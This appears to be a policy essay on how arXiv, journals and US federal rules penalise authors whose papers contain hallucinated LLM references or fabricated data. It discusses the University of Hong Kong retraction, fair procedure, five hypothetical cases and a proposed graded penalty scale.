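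Early confirmation would also stop a genuine co-author from denying that they agreed to the paper once somebody finds a false reference. A co-author who denies agreeing is accusing the submitter of something much worse than carelessness, so arXiv needs a reliable way to test the claim. If there is no record either way, arXiv should have to show that the co-author agreed, because hardly anyone can prove that they didn't.

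Waiting for ten people to confirm could delay an honest paper by days. arXiv could avoid this by posting the paper before everyone confirms, as long as it bans only authors whose consent it has established.

### The University of Hong Kong case

Bai's *Forty years of fertility transition in Hong Kong* (2025), a retracted paper from the University of Hong Kong, has six authors. The university treated them very differently from one another. The paper uses official data from 1981 to 2021 to argue that falling marriage rates are the main reason for the city's low fertility. Its authors include Bai Yiming, the doctoral student who was first author, and her professor, Paul Yip.

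In November 2025 a social media user claimed that many of the paper's references looked like AI hallucinations. Yip told reporters that Bai had used AI to help with the references and had not verified them. He said he learned this from Bai only after seeing the allegations online. Yip also said the other four authors had given advice and helped with data analysis, The Star reported. None of them replied to reporters in time for the article. Yip apologised on behalf of himself and Bai and promised a corrected version within days. But he denied any breach of academic integrity, saying that the paper's content was not fabricated and had passed two rounds of review.

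Yip was also on the journal's editorial board. The publisher's first notice, on 10 November, was mild. Four days later, the publisher announced in an editor's note that the journal was investigating under COPE's guidelines, according to The Standard's *HKU PhD students paper under investigation over suspected AI generated references*. The journal retracted the paper on 15 December.

The university announced its findings two days later. In a statement quoted by RTHK, it counted the loss of Yip's posts among its "disciplinary actions and appropriate measures" and left Bai's case to its disciplinary procedures. The Chinese science outlet 知识分子 still reported no outcome for her when it retold the case in August 2026.

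The university announced no measures against the other four authors, one of whom worked for the government's statistics department. If the paper had been on arXiv and the evidence had met arXiv's test, the announced rule would have banned all six authors for a year.

Treating the authors separately was fairer in principle, but outsiders can't tell whether the university got the details right. It listed Yip's stepping down as one of its measures, while VnExpress described it as a resignation. In its statement, the university blamed the student for the non-disclosure but didn't explain what Yip had done wrong. The public account of who did what also comes from Yip, who had an obvious interest in it, and the paper has no statement of each author's contribution. Nothing suggests that Yip's account is false, but a student whose supervisor has already described her mistake to the press needs a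 separate chance to respond.

### What supervision requires

Supervisors with many students can't look up every reference in every paper, but it is reasonable to expect them to ask whether the student used AI and who checked the result, and to look up a few references at random.

If 20 of the Hong Kong paper's 61 references were false, the lowest reported figure, a supervisor who spent ten minutes checking five at random would have had an 87% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − (41 × 40 × 39 × 38 × 37) / (61 × 60 × 59 × 58 × 57)). If only one reference had been false, the same check would have had an 8% chance of finding it. A supervisor who missed twenty false references therefore probably didn't check, although even a careful supervisor could miss a single one.

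Yip also had a clue that most supervisors don't get, because one of the untraceable references listed Yip as a co-author. The Standard reported that the article, "The effects of delayed marriage on fertility in Hong Kong", could not be found in the issue of the *Journal of Family Issues* given in the reference. The paper cites it twice in its background section, beside another article with Yip's name on it. Robert Davison, who edits the *Information Systems Journal*, told reporters that he quickly spots fake citations in his field, some of which name him as the author.

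The supervisor also needs to see the final version. The journal accepted the paper on 11 September 2025, but eight of its references give 20 September as the date the authors consulted the source. Somebody was apparently still editing the reference list after the referees had finished, and perhaps after some co-authors had last read it. The dates do not show when the false references were added.

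After the case, HKU promised to strengthen mandatory training and assessment on using AI in research. That may help, but general guidance on AI can't replace a supervisor who asks about a particular manuscript.

A supervisor's penalty should fit the failure to supervise. Removing Yip from research committees fit fairly well, because those committees help oversee other people's research. The associate deanship was less connected to that failure, since Yip's responsibilities there were institutional advancement and knowledge exchange. A ban on posting papers would have been worse than either, because it could have harmed Yip's other students.

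### What a fair procedure contains

Before penalising an author, an institution should tell them what they are accused of, show them the evidence and give them time to answer. Somebody who did not bring the charge should decide the case and give reasons, and the author should be able to appeal to somebody else. The table compares the procedures at arXiv, at a typical journal and in a US federal misconduct case, which a university investigates first.

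| Safeguard | arXiv | Typical journal | US federal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | An email explains the violation but can announce the ban at the same time | The editor usually writes to the corresponding author before retracting, but may reject a submission without asking | The university notifies the researcher in writing by the start of the inquiry |
| Evidence | A moderator documents the problem; arXiv does not promise to share the full record | The editor usually lists the disputed references | The researcher gets the draft report and access to the evidence behind it |
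| Time to answer | No guaranteed time before the ban | The editor sets a deadline | 30 days to comment on the draft report |
| Decision-maker | A section chair confirms the moderator's finding | Often the editor who raised the problem, sometimes with the publisher's ethics team | A university official other than the one who runs the process; the Office of Research Integrity then makes its own decision |
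| Reasons | The email explains the violation and how long the ban lasts | A rejection letter or retraction notice, sometimes with little detail | A written report with findings on each allegation |
| Appeal | Sometimes available | A complaint to the journal or publisher; COPE can review the process but not overturn the decision | An administrative law judge, if the researcher appeals within 30 days of the office's charge letter |

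Journals can reasonably offer authors fewer protections than the federal system does because most journal decisions have milder consequences for authors. Davison rejects a paper with fake references immediately and informs the authors' institutions only if the case is particularly severe. But a journal that writes only to the corresponding author may hear only one side of a dispute between authors, so it should write separately to each author who faces an individual penalty.

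arXiv's procedure has some real safeguards. A section chair has to confirm the moderator's finding, and Dietterich told a reporter, in an email that Slashdot quoted, that authors can appeal. A second person's confirmation is useful, particularly because reference checkers raise so many false alarms. However, under arXiv's moderation policy, section chairs seldom override a moderator's judgement of a paper's content. If they are equally deferential about bans, their confirmation adds little.

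Authors also may not get the promised appeal. arXiv warns on its enforcement page that the option "will not always be available", depending on the type of violation and on limited staff time. Dietterich's statement is more specific to these bans, so it probably reflects current practice, but an author who relies on the published page can't be sure of a hearing. arXiv should state the right to appeal on that page.

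arXiv should also explain which arguments can succeed on appeal. An author might show that the cited work exists, that the false reference came from a database, or that they never agreed to be an author. It is much less clear whether arXiv would accept a co-author's argument that they did not handle the references.

In ordinary moderation disputes, arXiv sometimes will not consider an appeal until a conventional journal has accepted the paper. That requirement may be sensible when the dispute is about the quality of the research. But an appeal on those terms would be nearly useless against a one-year ban, because peer review could take up much of the year.

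### Careful hearings and the number of cases

arXiv can't give every author a federal-style hearing, since even quick decisions and appeals would be a heavy burden, as Richardson told Times Higher Education. Joint responsibility saves arXiv from working out who was at fault, but it also multiplies the number of people who can appeal.

Suppose arXiv acted on 3,000 papers a year, each with four authors. Reading a short reply from each of the 12,000 authors, at half an hour per reply, would take 6,000 hours, the work of more than three full-time staff. Giving each author a ten-hour hearing would take 120,000 hours, the work of more than 60. If only the authors who contested the facts received a full hearing, and a tenth of them did so, the hearings would take 12,000 hours. Even that is a lot for a server that relies on volunteer moderators, which is another reason to deal with most first offences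 by asking for a correction.

Some safeguards take so little work that every author should have them. Once a moderator has written up the problem, arXiv can send the moderator's note to the authors and ask for an explanation. It rarely needs to ban anyone before they reply, because it can protect readers by holding the paper. If an author is flooding the site with submissions, arXiv can hold those too.

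The other safeguards should be stronger for longer bans. For a ban of up to three months, it may be enough to give the author a week or two to reply and to require a second moderator to agree. The author has to be able to reply before the ban starts, because a three-month appeal wouldn't finish until the ban was over.

Before imposing a one-year ban, arXiv should consider each author separately and give them about 30 days to reply. Someone from outside the section should make the decision and give written reasons, and someone new to the case should hear any appeal. arXiv should guarantee the right to appeal, and either suspend the ban until the appeal is over or decide the appeal within a few weeks.

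A ban of several years, or one that other servers also enforce, needs a finding about what the author knew. arXiv is badly placed to make that finding, so it should normally wait for the author's university to investigate and base any such ban on the university's findings.

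## Five worked cases, from one wrong reference to an invented dataset

The five authors below are hypothetical. Each works at an American university on NIH-funded research, wrote a paper alone, posted it on arXiv and published it in a journal. These assumptions mean that the US federal rule applies and leave out the problem of co-authors. The outcome in each case depends on what the evidence proves, what the author knew, what harm followed, whether the author had done it before and how the author responded.

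### A real paper with the wrong authors

A neuroscientist asks an LLM to put 60 references into a journal's format. The LLM gives one of them the wrong authors, and the neuroscientist doesn't notice. When a reader complains, the neuroscientist finds the original list, which has the right names, and sends the journal a correction. None of the neuroscientist's earlier papers has the same fault.

The original list shows that the neuroscientist cited a real paper and that the LLM introduced the error. The harm is small because readers can still find the paper by its title, though its authors may lose a citation. The journal would correct the entry. arXiv would probably accept a new version and do nothing more, since a faulty database could have caused the same error and the paper alone can't show that an LLM did. Under the federal rule, this is at most negligence, and the names aren't research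 data. If the paper were a study of who publishes in the field, the names would be data, and the university would have to ask whether the neuroscientist knew that the LLM might change them.

A formatting tool is a much weaker excuse when many references are wrong. Sweden's national misconduct board examined a Lund University doctoral thesis with 14 fabricated references, some to works that do not exist. The author denied using AI, blamed stress and reference tools, and argued that errors confined to the reference list were not forgery. The board still found misconduct, and the author received a reprimand but kept the doctorate, according to Lundagård's *AI use suspected in Lund University doctoral thesis*. Swedish law covers gross negligence as well as intent (Halmstad University, *Misconduct in research is handed over to the Government Disciplinary Board*, 2025), so the board did not need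 to show that the author knew of a risk.

### Eight invented references from a first-time author

A doctoral student's first paper is a survey of research on sleep and memory. Eight of its 40 references are to works that do not exist. When the journal's editor asks about them, the student replies the same day, says that a chatbot suggested them, identifies the sentences that rely on them and offers a corrected version. The student did not know that chatbots invent papers, and nothing in the records contradicts this.

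arXiv would very likely ban the student for a year. Eight invented references are strong evidence, and the student's reply removes any doubt that an LLM produced them. Honesty therefore makes the ban more certain. The student could also easily have missed the rule, which Dietterich announced on X.

An editor could correct the survey if its conclusions hold without the eight references, but should retract it if they don't. The British Educational Research Association told Grove that its editors may reject an unpublished paper or ask for corrections, depending on how severe the errors are and where they appear.

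A federal finding of misconduct is unlikely. The references might count as data because the paper is a literature survey, but the student was not indifferent to a known risk. The university could close the case at the inquiry stage and send the student on a course. The result could change if the student had already taken a course that covered invented references, especially if the survey used the eight nonexistent works as evidence, for example by including them in a count of 30 out of 40 studies that found an effect.

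Two Danish decisions show how much such details matter. In February 2025 the Danish Board on Research Misconduct found that invented references in a research application were fabrication, but cleared the researchers because they had not been grossly negligent. They had not written the relevant passages and had followed their institution's guidelines for reviewing the application.

In May 2025 the board found that Hans Bonde, a former University of Copenhagen professor, had committed misconduct. The introduction to his manuscript contained ten fictitious passages and references, including a work by "John Doe". University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?* reports that the board gave weight to how many there were and to Bonde's experience. By those criteria, inexperience would help the student's case, but the number of false references, eight, would not.

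Bonde disputes the decision and has asked the board to reopen the case. According to a legal opinion he commissioned, references used only as background are generally not data. Thomas Riis, a law professor at the same university, replies that "data" should be read broadly, based on the law's preparatory documents. On the narrower American reading, ten invented references in an introduction would probably not be fabrication, regardless of the author's experience.

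### The same references after a warning

Now suppose that the survey's author has published before, and that six months earlier another journal wrote to them about two invented references in a different manuscript. The author replied that it would not happen again. The harm to readers is the same as in the student's case, but this author can't claim ignorance.

arXiv would again impose a one-year ban. It may never learn about the other journal's letter, and it can't have sent the warning itself under the announced rule, because an author whom arXiv caught six months ago would still be serving a ban. Anyone who has received only a warning will therefore look like a first offender to arXiv.

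The journal would choose between correction and retraction as it would for the student, since readers need the same protection. But it has a much better reason to inform the university. David Sanders, who supports both bans and retractions, told Grove that repeated hallucinated references might be misconduct in themselves if they show "intentionality or recklessness".

To make a federal finding, the university would have to show that the references were data and that the author was indifferent to the risk. The warning proves only that the author knew of the risk. If the author went back to the same chatbot and opened none of the works, the university could fairly infer indifference. If the author switched to a search tool that appeared to retrieve real papers, the mistake may have been careless. The Office of Research Integrity recommends checking a researcher's other papers and grant applications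 for a pattern, which could settle whether the author was indifferent or careless.

If the survey's results depend on the invented works, the university could find reckless fabrication, and supervision or certification would be a likely federal penalty. If the references are only background, there should be no federal finding even after the warning, and the university would have to act under its own policy. Federal findings are so rare that, in either case, the university is more likely to act under its own policy without one.

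### A results table with placeholder numbers

A postdoctoral researcher compares three ways of detecting tumours in scans. The results table contains placeholder numbers from an LLM, along with the LLM's note to replace them with the real ones. The researcher says this was a mistake and the experiments were finished before the paper went out.

arXiv would ban the researcher for a year. The note is almost identical to one of Dietterich's examples, as quoted by 404 Media, and arXiv would not need to find out whether the experiments took place.

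The journal needs to find out whether real results exist and whether they support the paper's conclusion. If the researcher can't supply them immediately, the editor can publish an expression of concern, according to the criteria in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance*. If the real results support the same conclusion, a correction may be enough, but the editor should first have the referees look at them, because the table they assessed was invented. If the conclusion fails, or no results exist, the journal should retract the paper.

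Under the federal rule, the table is made-up data reported as results, so the case depends on the researcher's state of mind. The researcher knew that the numbers were false when the LLM produced them, but may have forgotten by the time of submission. The best evidence of forgetting would be output files that predate the submission and contain different numbers. An abstract that quotes the placeholder numbers would count against the researcher, though less so if the LLM also wrote the abstract.

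The University of Arizona, summarising the federal guidance on AI, warns that researchers must prove honest error if an AI tool has altered their data. The same presumably applies to placeholder numbers. If the researcher can produce convincing older files, the university will probably make no finding of misconduct. If no experiments were done, the researcher's explanation fails, and the university should investigate the table as deliberate fabrication.

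### An invented clinical dataset

A clinician asks an LLM to generate records of 150 migraine patients who improve on a new drug, then removes some improbable ages and reports the data as measurements from a hospital. A colleague complains. The hospital has no record of the patients, and the chat history shows the request. The clinician blames a research assistant who never worked on the study.

The potential harm is far greater here, because doctors might prescribe the drug. The journal would publish an expression of concern while the university investigates, then retract the paper. The university would very probably find intentional fabrication. The federal factors on intent, impact and blaming others would all count against the clinician. The clinician could be debarred from federal funding for three years or longer.

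arXiv's one-year rule may not apply at all. Its test is whether the authors left LLM output unchecked, and the clinician checked the output carefully to make it convincing. There may also be no sign of fabrication in the paper. Once the university has reported its finding, arXiv could withdraw the paper and suspend the clinician under its general code of conduct, but it has not published a standard term for this.

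The date of the complaint could change the federal result, because the rule normally covers only misconduct from the previous six years. The eCFR lists exceptions for researchers who have since reused or cited the false material for their own benefit, and for misconduct that could seriously affect public health. A false drug study might well meet the second exception. If the clinician had labelled the records as simulated and used them only to test a statistical method, no sanction would be justified.

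### Where the rules diverge

| Hypothetical case | arXiv's one-year rule | Journal guidance | US federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, wrong authors | Probably no ban | Correction | No finding |
| Eight invented references, first-time author | One-year ban | Correction, or retraction if the conclusions depend on them | Probably no finding |
| Eight invented references after a warning | One-year ban | Same action on the paper; stronger case for telling the university | Finding possible if the references are data and the author was indifferent |
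| Placeholder results, apparently forgotten | One-year ban | Expression of concern, then correction or retraction | No finding if the records support the mistake |
| Invented clinical dataset | Rule may not apply; general code does | Retraction and referral to the university | Finding of intentional fabrication, with possible debarment |

arXiv's one-year rule and the federal rules diverge most for the doctoral student and the clinician. The student faces a one-year ban from arXiv for something that would not count as misconduct under federal rules. The clinician committed the worst misconduct of the five but might escape the ban, because arXiv judges what is visible in a paper and careful fraud leaves few visible signs.

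### Treating like cases alike

A fixed ban takes no account of differences that most people would think important. Committees can consider these differences case by case, but two committees may disagree about them.

| Cases compared | What a fixed one-year ban leaves out | What separate committees might disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong authors and invented works | The difference in harm, if moderators count both as hallucinated references | Whether an entry with a real title and false authors is an invented reference |
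| First-time author and warned author | The earlier warning and the student's prompt explanation | Whether the warning proves that the author knew of this particular risk |
| First-time author and placeholder table | The greater harm from false results | How much that harm should count when both authors were careless |
| Placeholder table and invented dataset | Intent, if arXiv gives the clinician a year as well | Whether to believe that the placeholder numbers were a mistake |

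Suppose each committee has a 70% chance of finding the warned author reckless on the same evidence. Two committees deciding independently would disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If recklessness meant a one-year ban and carelessness a warning, the penalty would depend largely on which committee heard the case. A fixed one-year ban would remove this element of chance, but if a year is too long for carelessness, it would punish every careless author too harshly.

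Even a single national board can reach decisions that look inconsistent from outside. The Swedish board that found misconduct in the Lund thesis dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, over allegedly hallucinated references in a book. Dignum denied that the references were fabricated and described "ordinary editing mistakes", according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026). The facts of the two cases may have differed, so the different outcomes don't show that either decision was wrong. But authors can't learn where the limit lies unless the board explains what distinguished the cases.

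University Post reports that Riis sees a risk of inconsistency between Danish universities, which handle the less serious cases themselves. He still opposes setting an exact threshold in advance, because decisions gradually show where it lies, as they have for plagiarism. That works only if people can read the decisions, so arXiv could publish short, anonymous summaries of its bans, with the number of false references and the reason for each penalty.

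### An illustrative graded scale

The scale below, for a preprint server, is illustrative. The server would also correct or withdraw the paper where necessary.

| Hypothetical case, from mildest to most serious | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Real paper, wrong authors | None |
| Eight invented references, first-time author who admits it | Warning on record; the author signs for the reference lists of the next three papers |
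| Placeholder results, with real data older than the submission | Three-month ban |
| Eight invented references after a warning | One-year ban |
| Invented clinical dataset | Ban of three years or more, after a university finding |

The neuroscientist gets no penalty because the cited paper exists and a reader can find it. A defender of the fixed ban could accept this and still object that a wrong reference can be hard to tell from an invented one, since LLMs also build false references from parts of real ones. A practical test is whether a reader could identify the intended paper from the reference alone. Some references will remain doubtful, and the server should treat those as errors to correct.

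The student's penalty is heavier because eight of the survey's sources do not exist, so the student can't have read them. The student is not banned because they did not know the risk and helped repair the paper. Grove reports that Sholto David thinks arXiv's policy "seems reasonable at first glance" but worries that tougher sanctions could be unfair, "especially to students".

A defender of the fixed ban would object that this lets everyone, including paper mills, offend once without being banned. The server could limit the damage by warning only authors who explain how the error happened and banning those who don't reply. A mill could have an LLM write the explanation, so the server would still need its other defences against mass submissions.

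The forgotten placeholder table ranks above the student's references because other researchers may build on false results. It ranks below the warned author's references because that author ignored a known danger, while the postdoctoral researcher apparently forgot. The second ranking is the least certain in the scale, and anyone who gives more weight to harm than to fault would reverse it.

Defenders of a fixed ban can also object that the three-month penalty rewards a good excuse. arXiv can't easily tell whether a file is older than the submission, and a dishonest author could change the file's date. arXiv could ask for a record that the author doesn't control, such as a log from the university's computing system. If there is none, it could impose the one-year ban and ask the university to investigate. This would sometimes be harsh on an honest researcher who worked on a laptop and kept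 poor records.

The warned author gets the one-year ban that arXiv now imposes for a first offence. A ban the first time might have prevented the second paper, but it would also have excluded every student who would have learned from a warning. Under this scale, arXiv would issue and record its own warnings. It can't see those that journals send, but it would at least know about repeat offences on its own site.

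The clinician's ban is much longer because the deception was deliberate and could have harmed patients. Three years matches the usual length of exclusion from US federal funding. Arguably, arXiv's rule was never meant for fraud, which universities and funders are better able to investigate, so arXiv has good reason to wait for the university's finding. But it will still need a longer penalty to impose when the finding arrives.
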